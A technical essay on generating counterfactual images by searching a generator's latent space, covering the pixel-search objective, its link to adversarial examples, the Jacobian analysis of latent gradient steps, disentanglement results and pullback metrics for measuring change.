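# Counterfactual images found by searching a generator's latent space

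## Counterfactual images, adversarial examples and latent codes

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scan of handwriting or the hair colour in a portrait. A counterfactual image is a version of the picture changed so that the classifier gives it a different, chosen label. Researchers make such images to learn what a classifier relies on. If changing only the hair changes the label from "black hair" to "blond hair", the label evidently depends on the hair. If the label changes only when the background changes too, the classifier probably has a fault.

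The idea of a counterfactual image comes from work on explaining decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling a person refused a loan, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 they would have got the loan. This describes the nearest case with a different outcome, which philosophers call the closest possible world, without explaining how the classifier works inside. For images, both "closest" and "possible" are hard to define.

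### The pixel objective

Let $f$ be a classifier with fixed weights, $x$ the original input, $x'$ a candidate for the counterfactual and $y'$ the output one wants. Wachter and colleagues look for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term is a classifier loss, which reaches zero when the output equals $y'$. The second is the distance between the candidate and the original. $\lambda$ sets the importance of the first term relative to the second. One solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search adjusts the input and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training, so any optimiser that can train the network can also run the search.

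A great deal depends on $d$, even for small tables. One of their examples was a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. With plain squared distance the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, a variable that can only be 0 or 1. As a first choice they recommended the sum of absolute differences, with each feature $k$ divided by its median absolute deviation (a measure of how much the feature varies across the data):

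$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

This distance allows larger changes in features that already vary a lot, and it tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result can be described in one sentence.

For an image, the features are pixels and the formula stays the same, but the search now tends to return an adversarial example, which is an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier's answer changes. Wachter and colleagues described the adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name" and warned that researchers would have to characterise natural images better before anyone could rely on counterfactuals as explanations for images.

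Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, ran the pixel search on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. Their network had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with the correct labels attached. This usually improves counterfactuals. They stopped each search once the network assigned the target digit a probability of 0.99, or after 500 steps. Many of their dozens of attempts produced nothing convincing. In the example they print, a 5 that should become a 1 gains visible noise and resembles no digit.

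Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains why this happens. Realistic images form a thin set, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. (For MNIST, with 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{1888}$ arrays and 60,000 training images.) The classifier gives every array one of its few labels, but those labels are unreliable far from the training data. Training images of different classes also lie far apart, so the nearest input with another label is probably too unlike any training image for its label to be reliable. The search still selects that input because its objective favours nearness.

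Researchers disagree about the underlying cause of adversarial examples. Freiesleben reviews several accounts: the examples sit in regions of low probability; they follow from the nearly linear behaviour of many networks; or they arise where a tilted decision boundary (the surface at which the label changes) runs close to the data. In a fourth account, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the patterns in adversarial noise do predict the label in the training data, although people don't use them. If so, the noise may accurately show what the classifier uses and still be no help to people as an explanation.

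### Are the two problems the same?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are, formally. Both the counterfactual and the adversarial example solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\neq y,$$

where $y$ is the original label. A different distance gives a different answer, but the same kind of problem. Why then does one answer explain and the other baffle?

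Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons for distinguishing adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, and Browne and Swift reject both. The first was that adversarial methods use the wrong distance, since they spread tiny changes over many pixels. But Su and colleagues flipped labels by changing a single pixel, and that change is sparse and visible yet explains nothing. The second was that adversarial images come from outside the space of real images and so describe no possible world. But such images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, and manipulated pictures are also part of the world.

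Browne and Swift attribute the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples to the meaning of the input's dimensions. Income and body-mass index mean something to the person who asks for the explanation. Even an objectionable counterfactual ("had you been of another race") explains the decision, if only by giving grounds to reject it. The redness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and the things people care about in a picture are spread over many pixels. Mathematically, though, a list of pixel values and a list of incomes are the same sort of object. Browne and Swift therefore wanted counterfactuals stated in terms of meaningful units inside the classifier. In their invented example, a hidden neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car" instead of "building". They conceded that such single-concept neurons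 appear to be the exception, and cited one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben denies that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same objects. A classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer would have no adversarial examples, because it makes no mistakes. It would still have counterfactuals, and the nearest one to a given 3 might be a real 9 drawn in much the same way. So an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be.

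He adds a second, less important difference. An adversarial example only has to lie within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original, while a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different label, because any unnecessary change misleads. For example, if a loan model ignores gender but an applicant's counterfactual changes both her income and her gender, she will wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision.

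The perfect-classifier argument seems right as a point about definitions, but it is less help in running a search, because the true label isn't in the formula and a person has to supply it. The categories also overlap. On Freiesleben's definitions, the closest input with a new label is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example if the new label is wrong. A mistake can also be what a developer wants to see. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, an edit might replace the grass with sand, leave the cow alone and get the label "camel". The edited picture is misclassified, but it is a very informative explanation because a person can see and name the change, which is Browne and Swift's point.

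Freiesleben doubts that a better measure of distance between images would solve the problem, though he leaves this open as an empirical question. Adversarial images look almost identical to their originals, so any sensible measure should count them as close, and the search will still find them. The other option is to restrict which images the search may consider.

### The latent objective

A generator $G$ is a network that turns a latent code $z$, a list of numbers, into an image $G(z)$. Its training aims at making typical codes decode to images like those in the training set. One can then search over codes:

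$$\min_z\;\ell\big(f(G(z)),y'\big)+\lambda\,d\big(x,G(z)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier loss for the target class $y'$. Both terms have the same purpose as before, and the classifier still receives an ordinary image. The only change is the variable being optimized, which limits the search to images that $G$ can produce.

Two early methods of this kind come from largely the same team. In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) applied the search to digits and faces. In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) applied their version, REVISE, to credit records. REVISE weights the distance by $\lambda$, as above, whereas xGEM weights the classifier loss, so a large $\lambda$ in one corresponds to a small $\lambda$ in the other. The methods are otherwise the same, and both need an encoder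 $F$, a network that estimates the latent code of a given image.

1. Encode the original image to get a starting code, $z_0=F(x)$.
2. Decode the current code and compute the two terms of the objective on the resulting image.
3. Take a small step down the gradient: $z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z\big[\ell(f(G(z)),y')+\lambda\,d(x,G(z))\big]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Decode again. If the classifier now returns $y'$, stop and keep the image; otherwise go back to step 2.

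Step 3 of the algorithm box in the xGEM paper has a plus sign, which would give gradient ascent instead of descent. By the chain rule, the classifier's part of the gradient is $J_G(z)^{\top}\nabla_x\ell$, where $J_G$ is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code. The classifier determines the pixel change that would lower its loss fastest, and the generator's derivatives convert it into a change of code. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so it does not work on a system that returns only labels, even though both papers have "black-box" in their titles.

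Step 4 also weakens the claim that the method finds the smallest change. The xGEM definition specifies the minimum of the objective at a fixed $\lambda$, but the procedure in the text returns the image at which the label first switches. That image lies just across the boundary on one path, and a shorter path may exist. REVISE partly addresses this by trying several values of $\lambda$.

The xGEM paper illustrates the method with a toy example. The data points lie on a parabola in a plane, and a straight line separates the two classes. A generator maps a one-number code to points on the parabola. An adversarial search can move anywhere in the plane and may cross the line far from the parabola, while the latent search can only move along the parabola until it reaches the line.

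A realistic counterfactual is generally farther from the original input than the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. As a made-up example, let the data lie on the curve $G(z)=(z,z^2)$, let the classifier switch at height 1, and start from $z=0.5$, which is the point $(0.5,\,0.25)$. The shortest way to change the decision is to move straight up by 0.75 to $(0.5,\,1)$, but no data point lies there. The latent search moves along the curve, where height increases with $z$, so it raises $z$ until it reaches $(1,1)$, which belongs to the data but is 0.90 from the start.

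The toy example is easier for the method than real images are, in two ways. Its generator traces the data exactly, and its code is a single number, so one direction of the code cannot mix several properties. Joshi and colleagues list xGEM's reliance on the generator as a stand-in for the data manifold among its limitations.

On MNIST, the generator turned 100 numbers into a 784-pixel image. As the image changed from a 5 to a 7, the classifier labelled it an 8, and it still returned 8 for images that already looked like 7s to a person. These images are useful because they show where the classifier's boundary differs from the human one. A second experiment used the method on faces to test whether a hair-colour classifier depended on gender.

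Searching over latent codes can still produce an impossible counterfactual. In a credit example from Joshi and colleagues, REVISE proposed a client whose largest bill of the past six months was about 1,549 but whose most recent bill was about 2,060. The generator had learned the data well enough to produce a plausible-looking record, but not the rule that the most recent bill cannot exceed the largest.

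Theobald and colleagues found the same weakness in images. They ran REVISE on the digit classifier where the pixel search had failed, and generally got cleaner results. But one edit from 5 to 1 produced an arbitrary symbol, which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.99 of being a 1. They attribute this to the generator, which devotes most of its code space to well-populated regions and squeezes the empty gaps between classes into thin layers. The output of a classifier trained on pixels can jump from near 0 to near 1 inside such a layer, so the search stops there, before reaching a digit. To fix this, they trained a set of classifiers on the codes themselves. They report that this gives realistic digits, but it replaces the original classifier instead of explaining it, and they say it cannot be used to debug an existing one.

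*Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2024 survey by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, describes a related danger. The optimiser can push $z$ outside the region from which the generator drew its codes in training, and then nothing ensures that the decoded image is realistic. Searching the latent space reduces the risk of adversarial examples by an amount that depends on the generator.

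### Kinds of generator, and what each one's code is

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code (strictly, a bell-shaped distribution over such lists), and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, the prior, so that random draws from the prior decode to plausible images. REVISE and the digit experiments of xGEM used VAEs, which already include the encoder needed for step 1.

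In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns by competing with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. The code is a vector of random numbers. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of a real photograph is a separate task, called inversion. StyleGAN, a GAN widely used for faces, first converts the random vector into a "style" vector, and many editing methods work on the style vector.

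A normalizing flow is a chain of functions, each with an exact inverse, that maps random noise to images. Running the chain backwards gives the code of any image, up to rounding error, but the code needs as many numbers as the image has. Every pixel array has a code, even meaningless noise, so a flow makes unrealistic images improbable but does not exclude them as a small code can.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures. To generate an image one starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. The natural latent code is the starting noise, an array as large as the picture, and it determines the picture only if the procedure adds no fresh noise on the way. Many counterfactual methods therefore search for no code at all. They steer the denoising with the classifier's gradient, using the identity

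$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y')=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y'\mid x),$$

in which the diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and the classifier the second. A classifier trained on clean pictures handles half-noisy ones badly. As Kirilenko and colleagues describe, the method DVCE deals with this by estimating the clean image in one step, and DiME by denoising in several.

Latent diffusion saves computation by compressing the image into a smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion process runs on that grid, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. "Latent" here usually means the compressed grid. The grid keeps the layout of the image, with its top left corresponding to the image's top left, so it is more like a thumbnail than a list of properties such as age or hair colour.

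A diffusion autoencoder represents an image with two codes. An encoder produces the semantic code, a compact vector meant to hold the image's content, and a diffusion model conditioned on that vector does the decoding. Running the denoising backwards produces the noise code, which is as large as the image and holds the remaining fine detail. To make a counterfactual, one typically changes the semantic code and keeps the noise code.

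### Three questions about the latent search

Each step of the algorithm assumes that moving along a direction in code space changes the image in a way people recognise. A person learns something from the result only if they can name the change. If one direction alters hair, age and lighting together, the viewer is in the same position as the loan applicant whose gender changed for no reason.

The search also takes steps of a certain length, and some versions measure $d$ between codes rather than images. Does distance between codes match what people consider a small change?

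The search starts from the code $F(x)$. If decoding that code gives a slightly different face, or a scan without the lesion, the image has changed before the search begins. This raises the question of whether a real image has a recoverable code at all.

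## What the mathematics says about the direction of a latent search

Even when they start from the same picture and use the same classifier, a pixel search tends to end in noise and a latent search in a recognisable digit or face. A short calculation explains most of this difference and shows that the latent search guarantees little else.

### One step, followed into the image

Let $x=G(z)$ be the current image and $g=\nabla_x\ell$ the pixel gradient, which lists how quickly the classifier loss $\ell$ rises as each pixel value increases. A pixel search subtracts a small multiple of $g$ from the image. A latent search changes the code $z$ by $\Delta z=-\eta J^{\top}g$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian, written $J_G(z)$ earlier.

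The Jacobian enters a second time when the generator turns that change of code into a change of image:

$$\Delta x\;\approx\;J\,\Delta z\;=\;-\eta\,JJ^{\top}g.$$

The approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$. A pixel search moves the image by $-\eta g$, so to first order the two methods differ only by the matrix $JJ^{\top}$. (If the objective includes a distance between images, the gradient of that distance passes through the same matrix and can simply be part of $g$.)

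A singular value decomposition makes the matrix easier to read. It writes $J=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in code space, the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions in image space, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_i$. When the code moves a small distance along $v_i$, the image moves $\sigma_i$ times that distance along $u_i$. Substituting gives $JJ^{\top}=U\Sigma^2U^{\top}$, or

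$$\Delta x\;\approx\;-\eta\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(u_i\cdot g)\,u_i.$$

The directions $u_i$ with nonzero singular values span the tangent space of the generator's image set, which contains the directions in which the picture can start to move and still be one that $G$ can produce. Any part of the pixel gradient orthogonal to this space drops out of the sum. The gradient's component along each of these $u_i$ is multiplied by the square of that direction's singular value, because the singular value is applied once on the way from pixels to code and again on the way back.

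In Joshi and colleagues' digit experiment, the generator turned 100 numbers into 784 pixels, so at every step the search was unable to move in at least 684 of the 784 perpendicular directions. With a normalizing flow, the search can move in all of them, because the flow's Jacobian is invertible. The flow can only slow the search in bad directions, by having small singular values there.

A made-up image with two pixel values shows how strong that effect can be. The first axis runs along the data manifold and the second points straight off it. The pixel gradient is $(1,10)$, so the classifier responds ten times more strongly to the unrealistic change, and a pixel search moves ten times further off the manifold than along it. If the singular values are 1 and 0.01, the components for the latent search are $1^2\times1=1$ and $0.01^2\times10=0.001$, so it moves a thousand times further along the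 manifold than off it.

The latent search makes slower progress as a result. To first order, a step lowers the loss by $\eta\,g^{\top}g=101\eta$ in the pixel search and by $\eta\,g^{\top}JJ^{\top}g=1.01\eta$ in the latent one. The latent search loses about 99% of the decrease available to the pixel search, so the image has to move much further along the manifold to get the same change of label.

### When are the unwanted singular values small?

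The value 0.01 was an assumption. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2022) gives conditions under which it holds. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, and a normalizing flow is one by construction. The paper models the data as a thin sheet, meaning a low-dimensional manifold with a small thickness $\delta$ in every perpendicular direction.

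Their theorem for flows uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the data's probability distribution and the flow's. If this divergence stays below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, then as $\delta$ goes to zero, so does the entry of $JJ^{\top}$ for every direction perpendicular to the manifold.

The proof begins with a divergence below $\epsilon$, which implies that more than $1-\epsilon$ of the flow's probability lies inside the sheet. A flow gives a region of images the same probability as the matching region of codes. Because the density of codes has a maximum, the matching region must be fairly large to hold that much probability. As the sheet gets thinner, the image distance across it shrinks, but the corresponding code distance does not. The singular value is the ratio of image distance to code distance, so it goes to zero.

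This result describes a limit and gives no figure for any real thickness. It also assumes that the fit stays good as the sheet thins, which requires the flow to squeeze more and more strongly.

For GANs and autoencoders, the same conclusion needs stronger premises. The generator's image set must contain the entire data manifold and extend past it in the direction considered (where it doesn't extend, the search cannot move anyway). The proof draws a line through the sheet, between improbable images on either side, without leaving the image set. The line has a fixed length in code space, but its length in image space is at most about $\delta$, so the singular value again shrinks with the thickness.

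It would not be safe to assume full coverage in practice.

In Dombrowski and colleagues' face experiment, the GAN failed to reproduce an arm and blurred details in busy backgrounds, and the edits then changed those backgrounds further. The theorem also doesn't cover how to find a starting code. The researchers point out that even a perfectly trained GAN may have no unique code for an image, and that an autoencoder inverts exactly only if it is perfectly trained and its code has as many dimensions as the data.

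### What the experiments checked

The cleanest test used points on a helix in three-dimensional space, where the manifold is known exactly, with the upper and lower halves of the curve as the two classes. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for gradient steps on the raw coordinates and 0.01 for steps on the flow's code. The flow's Jacobian was also nearly flat in two of its three directions, and the third ran along the curve, as the theorem predicts.

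Dombrowski and colleagues then computed the same spectrum for their image flows, averaging over 100 pictures per data set, and found a few large values and very many small ones. This confirms that the flow squeezes most directions, but not that it squeezes the right ones, because the true manifold of photographs is unknown.

The experiments covered four image tasks, and each classification search stopped at a target probability of 0.99. A second model, trained separately, then evaluated the results.

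| Data | Change requested | Main model | Second model | What visibly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4 to 9 | 99% accuracy | 92% | The gap at the top closed into a loop; slant and stroke width stayed |
| CelebA faces | not blond to blond | 94% | 85% | Mostly the hair |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | healthy to enlarged heart | 86% | 70% | The central region brightened, like a larger heart |
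| Mall camera frames | more or fewer pedestrians | counting error 0.63 | 0.72 | People appeared at the edges and in dark areas, or floor tiles replaced them |

The second model accepted the latent edits far more often than the adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the edits are more than noise tuned to one network, but weaker evidence that they explain that network. An edit that exposes a fault peculiar to the main classifier should not change a different model's prediction, so the test counts against the explanation a developer would most want. Two models trained on the same pictures can also share a shortcut.

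The distances show a similar pattern. In the hair-colour task, the adversarial examples were on average 2.8 from their originals in pixel distance, and the latent edits were 19.1 away. In code distance, the adversarial examples were farther away, at 474 compared with 138 for the latent edits. The two-pixel example shows why, since at a singular value of 0.01, moving one unit off the manifold requires moving 100 units in code space. The agreement is partly built in, because the same flow steers the search and defines the code distance.

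Dombrowski and colleagues leave the distance term out of their objective, which makes their method the special case of Joshi and colleagues' search with $\lambda$ near zero. When they put the term back, the results stayed closer to the original, but the second model accepted fewer of them and the search took longer. They also tried a method by Zhao and colleagues that samples codes around the starting point. It took a median of 15 minutes per image in a flow's very large code space and succeeded in 438 of 500 attempts, so the gradient substantially helps the search.

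### From flows to diffusion models

Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, carry the argument over to diffusion models and to flow matching, a related technique that trains a network to supply the velocity $v$ at which noise should move to become data. Run without fresh noise, such a model carries each starting point along a single path to a single output,

$$G(z)=z+\int_0^1 v(x_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau,$$

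and one can follow the path backwards, so $G$ is again a diffeomorphism.

Winkler and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the code, mapped through $G$, is the same as Riemannian gradient descent on the data manifold, up to corrections of order $\eta^2$. Riemannian gradient descent moves along a curved surface by taking the steepest downhill direction within the surface and following the surface's straightest path in that direction. The proof shows that a smooth map turns a short straightest path into another one with only a second-order error, and that the derivative of $G$ turns the gradient in code space into the gradient on the manifold. Steepness here depends on distances inherited from the code, which need not match distances in pixels. The theorem also covers codes that are not plain lists of numbers, such as rotations.

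Winkler and colleagues assume more than the 2022 result in one respect. They start from a generator that maps exactly onto the manifold, while Dombrowski and colleagues derive closeness to the manifold from how well the flow fits the data. A diffusion model whose starting noise has as many dimensions as the picture cannot meet this assumption when the manifold has fewer dimensions, because an invertible map cannot reduce the number of dimensions. For such a model, the argument relies instead on small singular values, which Winkler and colleagues expect but do not prove.

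Their experiments are on proteins. In one, the method moved 91.3% of a protein's building blocks into a target range of shapes, compared with 63.3% for a tuned version of the guided denoising described earlier. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every step has to send gradients back through the full generation process. For images, *LeapFactual* (2025) also uses flow matching to build counterfactuals, and its analysis of mixed class and residual features belongs with the shortcut tests below.

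### Gaps in the data

Both of Dombrowski and colleagues' theorems apply only near a single sheet of data. A counterfactual search has to move from one class to another, and the classes may lie on separate sheets. A continuous generator whose codes form one connected region, as they do when drawn from a normal distribution, produces a connected set of images. If it can produce 4s and 9s, it can also produce a continuous series of images between them, whether or not those images are digits. When the sheets are separate, the search has to cross the gap between them, where the theorems do not apply. The meaningless symbol that Theobald and colleagues' classifier classified as a 1 probably came from such a gap.

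In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) show the problem on a wavy surface with a hole in the middle. They trained a flow with three-number latent codes and a VAE with two-number codes, then ran ordinary gradient descent in each latent space. With both generators, paths entered the hole. The flow starts from a normal distribution, which has no hole, and a smooth invertible map cannot create one, so the flow can only make the region improbable. The next section covers their remedy, a pullback metric that assigns greater length to paths crossing the hole.

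Even a flow that has learned the data well can let the search pass through the hole, because training barely penalizes a small amount of probability there. If a flow places 1% of its probability in the hole and otherwise matches the data perfectly, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01, which is an excellent fit by the usual measure.

### Realistic changes to the wrong feature

Suppose the generator is perfect and the search never leaves the data. The edit can still mislead.

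Take two measurable features of a portrait, hair lightness and lipstick, and suppose that in the training photographs they always rise together, along the direction $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The generator then has only this direction to offer; let its singular value be 1. The classifier looks at hair alone, so the useful change is $(1,0)$. The latent search turns it into

$$u\,\big(u\cdot(1,0)\big)=0.6\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.36,\,0.48).$$

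The lipstick changes by a third more than the hair, although the classifier does not use lipstick. Every picture along the search path is realistic, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses lipstick.

The same difficulty affects an example that Dombrowski and colleagues use to recommend counterfactuals. In a data set where every circle is twice as large as every square, a classifier might use size instead of shape. They expect counterfactuals to reveal this by showing larger squares and smaller circles. But the data contain no large squares, so a generator that has learned the data faithfully cannot draw one. It can turn a small square into a large circle, but this changes both size and shape, so it doesn't show which one mattered. To separate the two, the generator has to produce pictures unlike any in the data. Strict realism therefore conflicts with detecting a perfect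 shortcut, which I think is the most serious limit on the argument.

Even when features vary independently, their singular values affect how much the search changes each one. Suppose hair has singular value 1 and lighting has singular value 3, and the classifier responds twice as strongly to hair, with gradient $(2,1)$. The image then moves by $(2\times1^2,\;1\times3^2)=(2,9)$, so lighting dominates the edit. These singular values depend on how the generator assigns codes to images. Rescaling one code number so that a unit of it produces three times the change would make the search move nine times as fast in that direction, even though the available images would be the same. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) makes the related objection that straight-line distances and directions between codes misrepresent the geometry of the image set.

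Another mistake is to read an edit as a picture of what the person would have looked like with, say, grey hair. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that training images alone cannot determine this. Two generators can produce exactly the same distribution of pictures and still edit a picture differently, with one adding wrinkles along with the grey hair and the other leaving the skin unchanged. This result concerns cause and effect in the pictured world. An explanation of a classifier claims less, since the classifier does give the edited picture the new label, but the viewer still cannot tell whether the wrinkles contributed.

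### Codes learned without labels

All this would be easier to handle if each number in the code controlled one semantic factor, that is, if the code were disentangled. A generator trained on unlabelled pictures is not guaranteed to learn such a code. Locatello and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the pictures alone do not determine a disentangled code.

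A rotation shows the idea. Let $z_1$ control hair and $z_2$ control lighting, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Define a second code by

$$w_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The entries of $w$ are also independent standard normal numbers, but raising $w_1$ alone changes both hair and lighting. A generator that first converts $w$ back to $z$ and then draws the picture produces the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabelled pictures can be evidence for one code over the other.

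The theorem extends this to any code with at least two numbers that are statistically independent and have a density. Infinitely many alternative codes give the same distribution of images, and changing one number of the original code changes every number of the alternative, as Locatello explains in the thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021). A learning method that perfectly recovers either the original code or an alternative is therefore entangled with respect to the other. The proof assumes independence, but the numbers in StyleGAN's style vector, for instance, need not be independent. In a longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold without this assumption.

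The consequence for the gradient search is less direct than it may seem. If $R$ is the rotation, the new generator's Jacobian is $JR^{\top}$, and

$$(JR^{\top})(JR^{\top})^{\top}=JR^{\top}RJ^{\top}=JJ^{\top}.$$

Rotating the latent code does not change the images that a plain gradient search produces. A disentangled code would not make the edits simpler, because the search changes both hair and lighting if the classifier responds to both. The choice of code matters when a method edits one entry at a time, or penalises the number of entries that change, in the hope that each entry corresponds to a nameable attribute.

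The theorem does not rule out a model learning a good code. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, and that a model may naturally settle on a readable code instead of a scrambled one. Labels can also help. To find out whether a particular generator has settled on a readable code, one has to change its codes and look at the pictures.

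## Why distance between codes is not yet a measure of change

Which code is nearest depends on how the generator arranges its codes, and two generators can produce exactly the same images from different arrangements. The nearest code with another label therefore may not give the smallest change that changes the classifier's label.

Suppose a code has one number for hair and one for beard. The classifier changes its label as soon as the hair number rises by 1 or the beard number by 2, so the nearest counterfactual changes the hair. If we stretch the hair axis tenfold and have the generator divide the hair number by ten before it draws, it can still draw every picture, and the same two edits still change the label. But the hair edit now needs a move of 10, so the nearest counterfactual changes the beard, and a viewer who sees only that picture doesn't learn that changing the hair would also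 change the label.

Leaving the distance out of the objective doesn't help, because how fast a plain gradient search moves along each axis also depends on the axis's scale.

### Does a fixed prior settle the layout?

The prior fixes the scale of the codes. VAEs and GANs usually draw their codes from a standard normal distribution, in which each number has a standard deviation of 1. Stretching the hair numbers tenfold would give them a standard deviation of 10, which would not match the prior.

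The prior does allow the code space to be twisted. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case. Let $T$ be any smooth, invertible map of the code space that leaves the prior unchanged. The generator $G\circ T^{-1}$, which undoes the map before drawing, then produces the same pictures with the same frequencies as $G$. The rotation in the last section is one such map, and it preserves distances between codes, but most of the others change them.

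For instance, suppose each code is a pair of numbers, and we rotate it about the origin by an angle of $30^\circ\times(r^2-1)$, where $r$ is its distance from the origin. This twist keeps each code on its own circle, where the normal density is constant, and preserves areas, so the prior stays the same. Suppose the search starts at $(1,0)$, with a hair edit at $(2,0)$ and a beard edit at $(0,1)$. Before the twist, the hair edit is nearer to the start, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.41 for the beard edit. The twist leaves the start and the beard edit in place, since both have $r=1$, but moves the hair edit by 90° to $(0,2)$, which is 2.24 from the start. The beard edit is now nearer, even though the prior hasn't changed.

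In practice, the distance between the same two pictures varies from one training run to another. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models from different random starts on each of two data sets: three classes of MNIST digits, with two-number codes, and CelebA faces, with 64-number codes. For each data set, they measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test pictures in every model. Relative to their average, straight-line distances varied more from run to run than distances along the curved set of decoded images (defined below). The $t$ statistics for the difference were −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. The table's $p$-values of 1.00 don't count against this finding, because the researchers used their own hypothesis as the null hypothesis. They also prove that straight-line distance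 can be the same across all equivalent generators only if the set of images is flat.

Something similar happens with classifiers built on pretrained encoders, without a generator. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, trained linear classifiers on the outputs of frozen encoders and searched those outputs for a change of label within a fixed distance and number of steps. On MNIST, two encoders differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in flip rate. Since the distance limit was the same for both, some of the gap may come from how each encoder spaces out its data. The position of the decision boundary also matters, because retraining only the classifier on the same encoder changed the results.

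### Measuring the picture instead of the code

One way to avoid the problem is to compare the decoded pictures. The simplest measures add up differences between pixels:

$$L_1(x,x')=\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|,\qquad L_2(x,x')=\Big(\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances between two images' pixels don't depend on the code, but they can be very poor measures of the change people see. Take a grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01, which few people would notice, gives an $L_1$ distance of 10,000 and an $L_2$ distance of 10. Adding an obvious blotch 30 pixels square, where each pixel changes by 0.3, gives an $L_1$ distance of only 270 and an $L_2$ distance of 9.

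LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares the features that a neural network computes from two pictures. Let $\hat h_k(x)_{ij}$ be the normalised features of layer $k$ at position $(i,j)$, on a grid of $H_k$ by $W_k$ positions. Then

$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{1}{H_kW_k}\sum_{i,j}\big\|w_k\odot\big(\hat h_k(x)_{ij}-\hat h_k(x')_{ij}\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

The weights $w_k$ are fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted versions of a small image patch looked more like the original. LPIPS therefore probably matches human vision better than pixel distance does. But judging blurred or noisy patches is a different task from judging whether adding a beard is a bigger change than changing the hair.

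Both measures compare only the two end pictures. The pullback metric instead measures how much the picture changes along the way. A small move $\Delta z$ changes the picture by about $J\Delta z$, and the squared length of that change is $\Delta z^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta z$. The matrix in the middle is the pullback metric, and adding up small moves gives the length of a path $\gamma$ from one code to another:

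$$M(z)=J^{\top}J,\qquad L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^{\top}M(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt.$$

The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic. To find it, a program decodes a chain of codes into pictures and shifts the intermediate codes to minimise the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pictures.

For the parabola $G(z)=(z,z^2)$ from the first section, $J=(1,2z)^{\top}$, so $M(z)=1+4z^2$. The codes −1 and 1 are 2 apart, and the straight-line distance between their images, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, is also 2. The distance along the parabola is 2.96, because the path goes down one side and up the other.

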